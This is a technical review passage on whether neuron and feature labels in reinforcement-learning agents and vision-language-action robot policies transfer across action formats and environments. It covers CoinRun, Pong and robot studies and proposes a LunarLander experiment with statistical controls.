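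If the draft causes the reversal, then the reversal comes from the action format, or at least from this way of producing real numbers. OpenVLA outputs each number once, with no draft to correct. LingBot-VLA also corrects a draft, so its features should show the same reversal, but the study reports no clamping results for it.

The violation test can miss this reversal. If an experimenter moved an object so that the robot should go left instead of right, a feature named "right" would turn off and the robot would go left, as the label predicts. But the feature could still have been pushing the robot left whenever it was active. The total effect of moving the object and the effect mediated by the feature would then have opposite signs, and only an intervention on the feature would reveal this.

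### Neurons labelled by what they write

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, label single neurons by their output rather than by the situations that activate them. Each neuron they study adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the activations passing through the network. Multiplying that list by the table the model uses to score output tokens shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely. If these tokens share a theme, such as slowness, that theme becomes the label.

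Häon and colleagues then clamped groups of 10 or 20 labelled neurons in OpenVLA. Groups labelled "fast" produced on average 27.7 per cent more arm movement than groups labelled "slow". On a physical robot with a related policy, π0-FAST, the "low" group gave the lowest paths and the "slow" group the slowest movements, while the "high" and "fast" groups gave movements much like those without clamping. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy already moved high and fast by default. In the speed test, the robot carried out the unclamped actions while the researchers recorded what the clamped policy would have done, so this result applies to single decisions, not whole runs.

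Both policies output tokens, so these experiments don't cover real-valued actions. The labelling method would have to change for an action expert, which outputs real numbers and so has no table of words to compare its neurons with. A researcher could label its neurons by the movement they add, but that would be a different kind of label. Häon and colleagues also found that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks, even when the action format stays the same.

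*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a similar method to pick ten motion neurons in OpenVLA, then steers them to make the arm move higher or faster. Clamping them at a fixed value of 20 cut average task success from 71.4 to 27.4 per cent in the height test and to 1.8 per cent in the speed test. It also didn't reliably produce the intended behaviour. The arm's average height fell in all four sets of tasks, and its average speed rose in two and fell in two.

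Two controllers that adjusted the clamp at every step kept success at 71 per cent or above, but they barely changed the height. In one set of tasks, the height rose from 1.056 metres to 1.058 with one controller and 1.062 with the other. Much of their advantage over the fixed clamp may therefore come from interfering less. One of the controllers also learned from a reward for completing the task, which could raise success regardless of how the neurons were labelled.

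The study includes a small test on X-VLA, which outputs real numbers. The fixed clamp again cut success, from 59 to 25 per cent, and average height again fell slightly, from 1.041 to 1.020. Strong clamping can evidently harm performance in both formats, but a label has to predict more than that harm. According to the study, a neuron's association with speed doesn't imply control over speed, because speed depends on several steps and the policy computes each action from the current observation alone.

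### Policies that learned from demonstrations

All of these robot policies learned mainly by copying recorded demonstrations, not from reward, so they provide limited evidence about the agents of Jiang and colleagues. A policy trained by imitation doesn't have to estimate future reward, so we can't use it to test whether value-related labels still hold when the action format changes. It may also copy demonstrators' habits that bring no reward, and a feature can closely match such a habit. The labels of neurons that promote words like "slow" also depend on earlier training on text, which a lander agent never had.

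If the reversal in π0.5 came from feeding draft actions back into the model, it is also unlikely to occur in a lander with throttles, because a standard PPO agent computes its mean throttle setting from the state in one pass and has no draft to correct. The lander is more likely to have the problem in the speed example, where the label still describes the neuron but the agent's behaviour no longer changes at the label's boundary.

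## Do labels hold when the environment changes?

Jiang and colleagues violated each label in the environment where they had found it, so we can't tell from their results whether a label would still hold if that environment changed. Whether it does depends on what changes and on which part of the explanation we want to reuse.

### What can change and what can carry over

Here is what five kinds of change would do to a lander agent that has finished training.

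| Change | Example | Effect on the agent's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | the craft starts further left | same activations in any given state, but different states come up |
| Physics | gravity is stronger | same activations in any given state, but different states come up |
| Appearance | the pad has a new colour | none, because the agent reads eight numbers; an agent that reads camera images may respond differently |
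| Reward | fuel costs more | none unless training resumes |
| Task | the craft has to land on a second pad | none in any given state, though the agent may lack the inputs it needs |

A trained network is a fixed function of its inputs, so stronger gravity can't change neuron 5's activation at position 0.27, or the engine the agent picks there, if the other seven inputs stay the same. A label that was right for every possible state would stay right in a new environment. But researchers fit labels to the states the agent happened to visit, and a new environment can include states where those labels are wrong. For example, neuron 5's two published labels disagree about a level craft at −0.30, so starting more landings on the left would lower the score of whichever label is wrong there. A neuron's effect can also persist in a new environment. Clamping neurons still steered Li and colleagues'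 driving agents in unseen, busier traffic.

When an agent is retrained from scratch, its neuron 5 has no connection to the old neuron 5. At most, the same kind of neuron appears again, such as a detector for both legs.

### Thresholds that move

The vocabulary of concepts may also change with the environment, because Jiang and colleagues place its cuts where one agent's value estimates change. In the earlier example, four states in order of height had values of 10, 12, 50 and 52, and the best cut was in the middle. If a new reward raises the second value to 48, a cut after the first state reduces the variance by 300, and a cut in the middle by only 121. The boundary between "low" and "high" therefore moves, although the four heights are the same.

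A change in physics can also move the cuts. A craft falling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a height of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At a height of 1 with *a* = 2, it can stop from speeds up to 2. If stronger gravity reduces *a* to 1, the limit drops to about 1.4, so the agent's prospects worsen at a lower speed.

Some changes to the environment don't move the cuts. For example, multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every variance by 100, so the best cut stays the same as long as the agent behaves the same way.

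A name such as X4 can thus refer to different positions in two environments. To test a label in both, an experimenter has to keep the original cut-offs, such as "more than 0.23 to the right", and fit new ones only for comparison. If a neuron in a retrained agent matches the new cut-offs much better than the old ones, the agent has the same kind of neuron but with a different boundary.

### Concepts that always occur together

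If two concepts are true in exactly the same training states, labels built from them get identical scores, and neither a better search nor more recordings will distinguish them. The labels make different predictions only in states where one concept is true and the other is false.

The best-known example concerns an agent's goal rather than a neuron. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and must collect a coin while avoiding obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right end during training, next to a wall, but in a random place in the test levels. The agent still moved competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the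 wrong goal.

The agent's score can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, that got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the trained agent kept moving right after missing the coin.

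A neuron that is on near the end of a training level would fit the labels "coin nearby" and "end wall nearby" equally well. A violation test can tell these labels apart only if the experimenter moves the coin and leaves the wall in place. Ending the test level earlier, with the coin still beside the wall, would move both together, so the experimenter could take the result as support for whichever label they had in mind.

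More varied training reduces the problem. The 2021 study also trained agents with different shares of randomly placed coins, and the failure became rarer as that share rose. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Even this limited variation would also provide states in which the two neuron labels disagree.

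### The opponent in Pong

Concepts can cause problems even when they don't coincide perfectly. In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the computer opponent follows the ball with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a correlation above 0.99 between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle.

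A correlation that high could easily mislead a label search. If both positions follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.99, the labels "ball in the upper half" and "opponent in the upper half" disagree in about 4.5 per cent of states. For a neuron that was active exactly when the opponent was in the upper half, the label about the ball would still get a Jaccard score of 0.91, close to the best of the published Blackjack scores.

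Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem because they had built SCoBots, agents whose decisions a person can follow. A SCoBot computes named quantities, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and chooses its action with a decision tree. The tree for Pong relied on the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, SCoBots and ordinary deep agents that had played well dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps for the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not reveal the problem.

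Hiding the opponent also produces a picture that an image-based agent never saw in training, and this alone might make it fail. The decision tree is better evidence because it shows which quantity the SCoBot used. Delfosse and colleagues also removed the opponent from the SCoBots' concepts, and the resulting agents could play both versions of the game. The equivalent test for a neuron label would keep every object visible but move the ball and the opponent separately.

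These are older results, but researchers still use the same design. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study of an agent in a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The study tested the agent with both placed at random, and the policy that resulted from this process solved the random versions while remaining readable. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses agents that learn to pursue one object, or two in sequence, to study how well an agent's training history predicts its behaviour in unseen surroundings. Reliable predictions would help an experimenter decide which concepts to separate first.

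### How many robot features are general?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) tried to count the features in robot policies that are useful beyond particular scenes. They called a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many episodes, and memorised if it is specific to one episode, scene or narrow variant of a task. Their data came from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robots.

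| Policy and data | Tasks in the data | Features | Classed as general |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 40 | 7,175 | 188 (2.6%) |
| π0.5, DROID | 1,545 | 6,649 | 719 (10.8%) |
| OpenVLA, part of LIBERO | 10 | 9,389 | 42 (0.4%) |

A classifier produced these counts. For each dataset, Swann and colleagues labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand, leaving out ambiguous ones, and fitted a formula to them. For LIBERO it is

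P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89*n* + 1.80*c* + 0.52*m* − 0.36*r*),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. Here *c* is the share of episodes in which the feature fires at all, and *n* is how many separate bursts it has in such an episode. The average peak activation is *m*, and *r* is the average length of a burst as a share of the episode.

The formula strongly favours features that fire several times per episode. Swann and colleagues describe a feature that fires once at the start of 73 per cent of episodes, when the arm is in its home position, whatever the scene or task. The formula gives it a probability of only 0.27. Even if it fired once in every episode, with the same strength and duration, the probability would be only 0.37. A feature for grasping lids of all kinds also counts as memorised, because few episodes involve a lid. Swann and colleagues acknowledge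 that their method probably undercounts general features.

They conclude that larger and more varied data lead to more general features. The comparison between LIBERO and DROID is weaker evidence for this than it looks in the table, because each dataset has its own scoring formula. A feature would score 0.39 with the LIBERO formula and 0.57 with the DROID one if it fired in 40 per cent of episodes, with 1.6 bursts in each, a peak activation of 0.05 and bursts that last a tenth of the episode. The same statistics would therefore count as memorised in one dataset and general in the other.

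### The dispute over memorisation

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* argues that the high share of memorised features comes from Swann and colleagues' method. Swann and colleagues average the activations for all the image patches and words in a time step before training the autoencoder, and they name features by inspecting the episodes in which those features fire. Their autoencoder has no more features than the layer has activations. The later study trains its autoencoder on each token's activations separately and uses four times as many features as the layer has activations. Many of its feature names held on new episodes, as the previous section described.

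Averaging can destroy information, but the effect varies by policy. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, π0.5 succeeded 81 per cent of the time when an autoencoder that treats tokens separately rebuilt its activations, but only 3 per cent of the time with one trained on averages. For another policy, X-VLA, averaging raised success from 51 to 80 per cent. Those averages were taken over the positions where a policy outputs its actions, whereas the main counts by Swann and colleagues come from the part of π0.5 that processes images and words. Swann and colleagues also tried keeping the word tokens separate, while still compressing each camera image into one vector, and found fewer than ten general features per layer.

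The two studies also define "general" differently. In the simulated tests of π0.5, the later study's new episodes show the same task with the objects moved, so a feature that is specific to one task can keep its label. Only the OpenVLA test includes a new task, and that task comes from the same group as the training tasks. The evidence therefore supports the claim that labels hold for new starting states and, in OpenVLA, for a closely related task, but it doesn't refute the claim that most features respond to a narrow range of scenes. Neither study applies both definitions to the same features. Doing so would show how much of the disagreement comes from the autoencoder and how much from the definition of "general".

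Some features keep their effect across tasks. Swann and colleagues amplified a π0.5 feature that is normally active when the gripper is above its target, and in three tasks the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. Amplifying a feature for carrying an object made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, again in three tasks. This is good evidence that these two hand-picked features keep their effect in tasks similar to the training tasks. Swann and colleagues also report that many features with a clear activation pattern had little or no predictable effect when amplified.

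### An object or the place where it usually stands?

Robot features have a problem similar to the one in CoinRun. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* points out that an object and its training location vary together in every learned feature, so a feature that seems to represent a bowl may represent the place where the bowl usually stands.

To separate the two, the researchers used the injection test mentioned earlier, giving π0.5 the activations recorded during another task in a different scene. Over 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm followed the recorded task's path 99.6 per cent of the time. In trials with a physical arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. With the recorded activations injected, the arm went to the old location in all 50 trials, even when its hand closed on nothing. The researchers concluded that the policy's movements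 depend on fixed coordinates.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. The researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at every position where it writes an action. They were therefore replaying something close to a finished movement, which would take the arm to the old location whatever the earlier layers represent. Without the recorded activations, the physical arm went to the object's new location, so the policy as a whole did use what the camera showed. A more informative test would move the object and check whether the activation of a feature named after it tracks the object or the old location.

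### From one trained agent to another

A method for finding features can carry over to another policy even if the features don't. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* finds key points in the arm's path, groups them into events by camera image, robot state and time, and ranks features by how their activation changes around those events. The same procedure runs on OpenVLA and π0.5, but intervening on the features affects the two policies differently. Changing single event-related features lowers OpenVLA's success rate. In π0.5, the image-and-language part barely responds to such changes, while the action expert fails when almost any selection of high-ranking features is changed. The procedure also groups events separately for each task, so it doesn't link "release" in one task to "release" in another.

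In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) tries to move concepts directly between agents that play Go on a 7×7 board. One agent learned with PPO, one with a DQN and one by copying an expert program. Pravetz sorts each agent's activations into 64 clusters and calls the clusters concepts, although they have no names or formulas. A small policy then chooses a move using only the cluster's number.

Replacing the cluster number with another one changed the move in 69.4 per cent of 2,500 tests. The small policy has no other input, so its choice has to depend on this number, yet Pravetz presents the result as proof that the concepts drive behaviour. The published p-value matches a comparison with a rate of 50 per cent, but if the number had no influence, replacing it would change no moves. A more useful test, which replaced the policy's moves with random ones for one cluster at a time, shows that how often a concept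 is active is a poor guide to its importance. Doing this for a cluster that covers 15.4 per cent of positions cut the win rate from 100 to 51.8 per cent, while doing it for the most common cluster, at 33.0 per cent of positions, lowered it by only 9.4 points.

To transfer a strategy, Pravetz matches each cluster of one agent with the most similar available cluster of another, then copies the first agent's small policy across. Two of the six pairings beat a standard Go program reliably, with win rates of 69.5 and 76.4 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for random play. A separate comparison of ways to match the PPO agent's clusters with those of the DQN agent makes these figures hard to interpret:

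| Matching method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All clusters mapped to a single one | 97.2% |
| Best one-to-one match | 68.8% |
| Random match | 48.4%, with a standard deviation of 33.7 points |
| Same number to same number | 9.2% |

The most successful method makes the agent follow one fixed choice in every board position, so a high win rate against this opponent is not evidence that the concepts kept their meaning. The average similarity between matched clusters was also only 0.021 and 0.045 for the two successful pairings, where 1 would mean the same direction. This is unsurprising because each network learns its own arrangement of activations, so its neurons need not line up with another's. All three agents played the same game, so the experiment changed the agent but not the environment. When Pravetz applied the method to the video game Breakout, the small policy did no better than random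 play.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to test whether two networks work alike without first explaining either one. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect how it solves the task. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The score is

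1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|,

where *n* is the number of rounds, with two comparisons in each, and *s* counts the comparisons in which the network's own variant is at least as close. If the two networks work alike, this happens about half the time, so *s* is about *n* and the score is near 1. If the network's own variant is always closer, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on networks that use known methods to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six methods and made 100 variants of each. Networks that used the same method scored high. The four methods that sort the numbers scored 0.43 on average against one another, but only 0.01 against the two that count them. On a sentence-completion task, language models scored 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within another, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies of how those models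 solve the task.

Sun and Toneva haven't applied the score to reinforcement-learning agents, and using it requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter for the task. It could show whether two landers trained under different gravity solve the landing task the same way. But the comparison allows for any linear transformation of the activations, including rotations like the one Bau and colleagues used to scramble the units of an image network. Two landers could therefore score close to 1 even if none of one agent's neuron labels fits any individual neuron in the other.

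## What experiments would establish that the explanations transfer?

No published study has fixed a neuron's label in one agent and then counted how often that label predicts behaviour under another action format. A small laboratory could do this on ordinary computers, using LunarLander and a simulated running robot. Most parts of the programme come from published work, but the programme as a whole and the changes in the last column of this table are proposals.

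| Part | Published model | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Jiang and colleagues: logical formulas for single neurons | PPO agents instead of DQN agents |
| Action formats | Yi and colleagues: discrete and continuous outputs on one network design, with the same training data | training by reward, a frozen network body, many training seeds |
| Retesting | *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*: names fixed on some episodes and checked on others | a second check under another action format or in another environment |
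| Intervention | Huang and colleagues: replacing a neuron's activation with its value from another input | putting the old activation back after a concept violation |

### Three outputs for one lander

Comparing agents across the two standard versions of LunarLander would not isolate the effect of action type, because only the continuous version lets an agent fire the main engine and a side engine together. An experiment can avoid this problem by using the continuous version throughout and changing only whether the network chooses engine settings from a fixed list or a continuous range.

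| Format | Main engine | Side boosters |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | off or full power | full left, off or full right |
| Fine bins | 11 settings from −1 to 1 | 11 settings from −1 to 1 |
| Real numbers | any value from −1 to 1 | any value from −1 to 1 |

An agent with discrete actions has coarser throttle settings than one with continuous actions, and it chooses from a list instead of computing a number. The fine bins separate these two differences because neighbouring settings are only 0.2 apart, so the agent has nearly the control of real-valued throttles but still picks from a list. Yi and colleagues used 512 settings, but they also cite a robot hand trained by reinforcement learning with only 11 per coordinate.

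PPO can train all three formats. In each, the policy network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and chooses the two throttle settings separately. Yi and colleagues found that discrete policies that choose each part of an action independently can combine pieces of two incompatible plans. If only one format had this weakness, the weakness would look like an effect of the format.

The numbers that describe an action must also mean the same thing in every format. Yi and colleagues described the robot's target position relative to either its current position or its base. Switching to the base lowered the success rate of their one-pass continuous policy by 21.4 points, but that of the one-pass discrete policy by only 2.4. A comparison that used only the base would have made continuous actions look much worse than they need to be.

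Since all three networks assign probabilities to throttle settings, the average setting is a common unit. If an agent that chooses from a menu gives 60 per cent to full left (−1), 30 per cent to off (0) and 10 per cent to full right (1), its average side setting is −0.5. Experiments should also report the probability that each booster fires, because an agent with real-valued throttles and the same average is at the edge of the range where the side boosters stay off.

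### Swapping the output layer and retraining the agent

The first experiment trains an agent in one format, freezes its three hidden layers, and trains a new output layer for each of the other two formats. Every neuron then has the same activation in a given state as before, so if a label stops predicting the action, the cause must be the new output layer or the new mix of states.

For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the new output weights show whether it still favours the same action. Suppose a neuron labelled "right of the pad" favours the left booster in the discrete-action agent. If it keeps that role in the continuous-action agent, the new output layer should give it a negative weight on the lateral throttle, because negative values fire the left booster. A positive weight would mean that the neuron now favours the right booster.

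Yi and colleagues started each of their large policies from the same pretrained network and froze none of it during training. That is the right way to compare how well the formats perform, but it doesn't show whether the same neurons survive training.

Freezing the hidden layers also has a drawback, because they may lack information that the new format needs, as in the earlier example where an on/off engine required only the concept "falling faster than 3". A new output layer can't recover that information. The laboratory should therefore report how well each converted agent lands, and convert agents from every format to every other.

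A second experiment trains separate agents from scratch in each format. A neuron in one agent has no fixed counterpart in the other, so the experimenter takes a label from one agent, finds the neuron in the other that fits it best on half of the landings, and tests that neuron on the other half. The best of 64 neurons will usually fit fairly well by chance, so the experimenter also needs to run the test on another agent trained in the same format from a different random seed, as a baseline. If the correlation between a label and its best-fitting neuron is typically 0.9 in agents of the same format and 0.6 in agents of another, the format matters. If it is 0.6 in both, the labels vary with the seed, and the format may have no effect.

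The next experiments should change the environment, one setting at a time. Gymnasium's lander has settings for gravity and wind. Gravity defaults to 10 and can't exceed 12, so experimenters can test only slightly stronger gravity, but they can weaken it as much as they like. Wind isn't among the eight numbers the agent observes, so the agent can detect it only through its effect on the craft. Each change should be tested both on the original trained agent and on agents retrained under the new conditions.

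The lander's throttles behave partly like switches because they have dead zones, so the last task should use controls without dead zones. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, fits because its six joints respond to every torque setting. In the discrete version, each joint gets three settings: full torque one way, none, and full torque the other way.

### From a label to a written prediction

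The procedure has six steps, which stay the same for every format and environment:

1. Record landings and divide them into three groups, for finding labels, writing predictions and testing.
2. Find the labels on the first group and fix their cut-offs.
3. Write a prediction for each label, using the second group.
4. In the third group, pick states at random and change them so that the label becomes false.
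5. Record the neuron's activation and the agent's action, then put the neuron's old activation back and record the action again.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 in the new setting, with the same labels and predictions.

Dividing the data by landing matters because neighbouring states are almost identical. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* trained its OpenVLA autoencoders on even-numbered frames and chose names using odd-numbered frames, so the two sets were barely independent, although its final check used whole new episodes. In that check, a name counted only if the feature fired in at least five of the new episodes and no single episode supplied more than half of the firings, and both conditions are worth copying. The study also chose all its thresholds before examining any feature.

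Several formulas will often fit a neuron about equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats explanations of neural networks as statistical estimates, recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. For the lander, the experimenter could keep every formula that scores within 0.01 of the best. Where these formulas disagree about a state, the experimenter can test that state and drop the ones that predict it wrongly, as with the two labels of neuron 5.

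A written prediction needs a direction and a minimum size. For a neuron labelled "more than 0.23 to the right of the pad", the prediction could be "When the craft moves left of 0.23, the neuron switches off and the average side setting rises by at least 0.1." It is correct only if both happen. The direction comes from the neuron's measured effect on the action in the first setting. The 0.1 threshold is arbitrary, but it has to be the same for every label and format.

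To violate the label, a program picks a random state where the label is true and replaces its horizontal position with that of a random state where the label is false. Random selection removes the main weakness of the four published violations, which is that Jiang and colleagues may have chosen them because they worked. It also produces some impossible states, such as a craft with one leg on the ground at a height of 1.2, and an agent's response to those is weak evidence of how it lands.

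One remedy is to accept a changed state only if the recordings contain a similar one, for example one with the same leg contacts and every other variable within a tenth of its range. The experimenter should report how many states this rule rejects. If it rejects nearly all of them, the label's concept never varies independently of the others in this environment, and no violation test can isolate it. A second remedy is to search the recordings for pairs of states that differ in the label but are otherwise close, which requires no editing of states.

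Restoring the neuron's old activation shows how much of the change in action went through the neuron. Suppose the average side setting is −0.7 before the violation, 0.1 after it, and −0.2 once the old activation is restored. The violation moved the setting by 0.8, and 0.3 of that, or three-eighths, depended on the neuron. But the left booster fires only below −0.5, so restoring this neuron alone isn't enough to turn it back on.

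An experimenter can restore a neuron's old activation in the new state or insert its new activation in the old state. For real-valued throttles, both interventions change the mean setting by the same amount if the neuron is in the last hidden layer. For menus and bins, the effects can differ because the network converts scores into probabilities, so the experimenter should test both interventions.

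### Controls

A label can pass this procedure for reasons that have nothing to do with its neuron. Each control below tests one of them.

| Control | What it would mean if the control did as well as the label |
|---|---|
| An equally large change that keeps the label true | the agent responds to any movement of that size |
| Restoring a randomly chosen neuron instead | most neurons in the layer have a similar effect |
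| Labels shuffled among neurons | any plausible label would have passed |
| A rotated layer | single neurons are no better than random mixtures |
| Random hidden layers with a trained output layer | the label reflects the inputs, not what the agent learned |
| A second agent's action as the prediction | knowing the task is enough |

Shuffling labels between neurons is fair only if the neurons are active about equally often. Otherwise, a label that is true in 50% of states could be assigned to a neuron that is active in 5% of them, and would fail because of that mismatch alone.

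To make the rotated layer, the experimenter replaces the 64 neurons with random mixtures of them, as Bau and colleagues did in an image network, and adjusts the output weights so that the agent behaves as before.

The control with random hidden layers guards against mistaking chance correlations for learned concepts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The usual analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a great many regions without correcting for their number. The paper reproduces the mistake with an untrained language model, some of whose activations on 300 film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* ran a similar check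 with an untrained copy of OpenVLA, and none of its features qualified for a name.

An untrained lander agent would act almost at random, so its actions would be a poor comparison. A proposed alternative is to train only the output layer and leave the hidden layers random, so that the agent learns to act but its hidden neurons learn nothing. Some of these agents may land badly, which the experimenter would have to report.

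The last control is the hardest to beat. A second agent, trained in the same format from another seed, can stand in for the chart of best play that Blackjack has and the lander lacks. The experimenter gives it the state before and after each violation and uses its change of setting to predict the first agent's. Suppose the two predictors do as follows in 246 violations:

| | Second agent right | Second agent wrong |
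|---|---|---|
| Label right | 170 | 27 |
| Label wrong | 22 | 27 |

Here the label is right in 197 cases, or 80 per cent, and the second agent in 192, or 78 per cent. Only the 49 cases where they disagree can show which predicts better, and the label is right in 27 of those and the second agent in 22. A fair coin could easily produce that split, so this label predicts the action no better than general knowledge of the task does. The label could still be a correct description of how this agent arrives at the action, and restoring the activation tests that.

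### How many agents and how many trials?

If a label's predictions come true about 80 per cent of the time, the number of independent trials needed to measure that share to within 5 points, with 95 per cent confidence, is

n = 1.96² · 0.8 · 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report four.

The word "independent" matters more than the number. Violations in the same agent share its weights, so their results tend to agree. If ρ measures how strongly the results of two trials in one agent correlate, and each agent contributes m trials, then

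effective trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

Nobody has measured ρ for neuron labels. A value of 0.1 would mean that the true accuracy varies between agents with a standard deviation of about 13 points, which seems plausible. With that value, the margin of error would be as follows:

| Agents | Trials per agent | Total trials | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 246 | 25 points |
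| 5 | 50 | 250 | 12 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 11 points |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 9 points |
| 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 5 points |

Running 1,000 trials instead of 50 in each of five agents gains almost nothing, so the sample size should be the number of agents, each trained from its own random seed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote" rather than an evaluation. Yi and colleagues trained each of their large policies from a single seed, and their five evaluation seeds varied only the test runs. We therefore can't tell whether the gap of about 1 point between their best discrete and continuous policies would persist if the policies were retrained.

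Comparing two formats takes more agents than measuring one. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each format needs about

15.7 · σ² / Δ²

agents, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured accuracy between agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies this formula to its own runs, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. It arrives at 16 seeds per method for a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. With the larger spread assumed here, and 50 trials per agent, σ is about 0.14. Thirty agents per format would then be enough to detect a drop of 10 points, but a drop of 5 points would need about 119.

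The comparison needs fewer agents if the hidden layers are frozen, because both output layers then use the same neurons. The experimenter can subtract one accuracy from the other for each set of hidden layers, which cancels much of the variation between agents. If the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.5, 15 shared sets of hidden layers give the same precision as 30 separate agents per format. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compares its methods in a similar way, across 50 shared seeds. But agents that share only a seed soon learn different things, so pairing them would probably help less.

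A small study rarely finds a significant drop, so failing to find one doesn't establish transfer. Partly for this reason, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, advise against yes-or-no significance tests and recommend reporting the range of effects compatible with the data. The laboratory should decide in advance how large a drop it would tolerate. If it tolerates 10 points, the whole 95 per cent interval for the drop has to lie below 10. With 30 separately trained agents per format, the interval extends about 7 points to either side, so the measured drop would have to be below about 3.

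Agarwal and colleagues ran five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that median scores from a handful of runs could rank the methods wrongly. Reporting an agent's best score during training instead of its final score changed the results by more than the real difference between methods. Yi and colleagues reported the best of the last five saved versions of each large policy, which favours the format whose scores fluctuate most. The lander experiment should therefore label each agent as it is at the end of training.

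One recommendation from Agarwal and colleagues, to summarise runs by the interquartile mean, would hide the failures that a test of transfer is meant to find. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Suppose labels predict 90 per cent of actions in 23 agents and 40 per cent in the other seven. The ordinary mean is 78 per cent, but the interquartile mean is 90 per cent because it excludes the seven agents in which the labels failed.

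Newer guidance is similar. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs per task for PPO and another 100 for soft actor-critic. Only about a third of the sets of scores were compatible with a bell curve. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30 per cent of PPO runs failed and fell outside the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend showing the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile rather than a confidence interval, which shrinks as runs are added even if the runs vary just as much. With 30 agents, the laboratory can simply plot every agent's accuracy.

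The experiments also need a rule, set in advance, for handling failed runs. If 30 per cent of agents never learn to land, getting 30 usable agents takes about 43 runs. Tanaka and Mahmood found that normalising the activations, including those of the last hidden layer, made PPO more consistent. That would reduce the number of runs needed, but changing one neuron's activation before the normalisation would also rescale all the others, so the effects of single neurons would no longer be additive.

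Results from a few seeds can look more precise than results from many. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of fast simulated tasks, the 95 per cent interval shrinks from about 90 per cent of the mean score with two seeds to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two of the tasks, however, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

Claims about particular neurons need a further correction, because testing 64 neurons at the 5 per cent level produces about three false positives when no label works. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by 64 and so requires a p-value below 0.0008. This stricter threshold requires more random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 are enough for a single test, because the smallest p-value they can give is 1/21, just under 0.05. The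 corrected test for 64 neurons requires 1,279. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions a milder alternative, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The main question, whether labels transfer on average, needs no such correction if the laboratory tests it once, over all the neurons it selected beforehand.

### Cost and the choice of small tasks

The full programme is large for a small laboratory but feasible. The lander experiments need 90 agents, 30 in each of three formats, plus 180 new output layers and another 90 agents for each environment in which the laboratory retrains them. HalfCheetah adds 90 more agents. At the 10 million steps per run that Tanaka and Mahmood used for PPO, these 90 would take 900 million steps, compared with 59 billion for the PPO runs in their study. The violations take almost no compute, since each needs only a few passes through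 a network with a few thousand weights.

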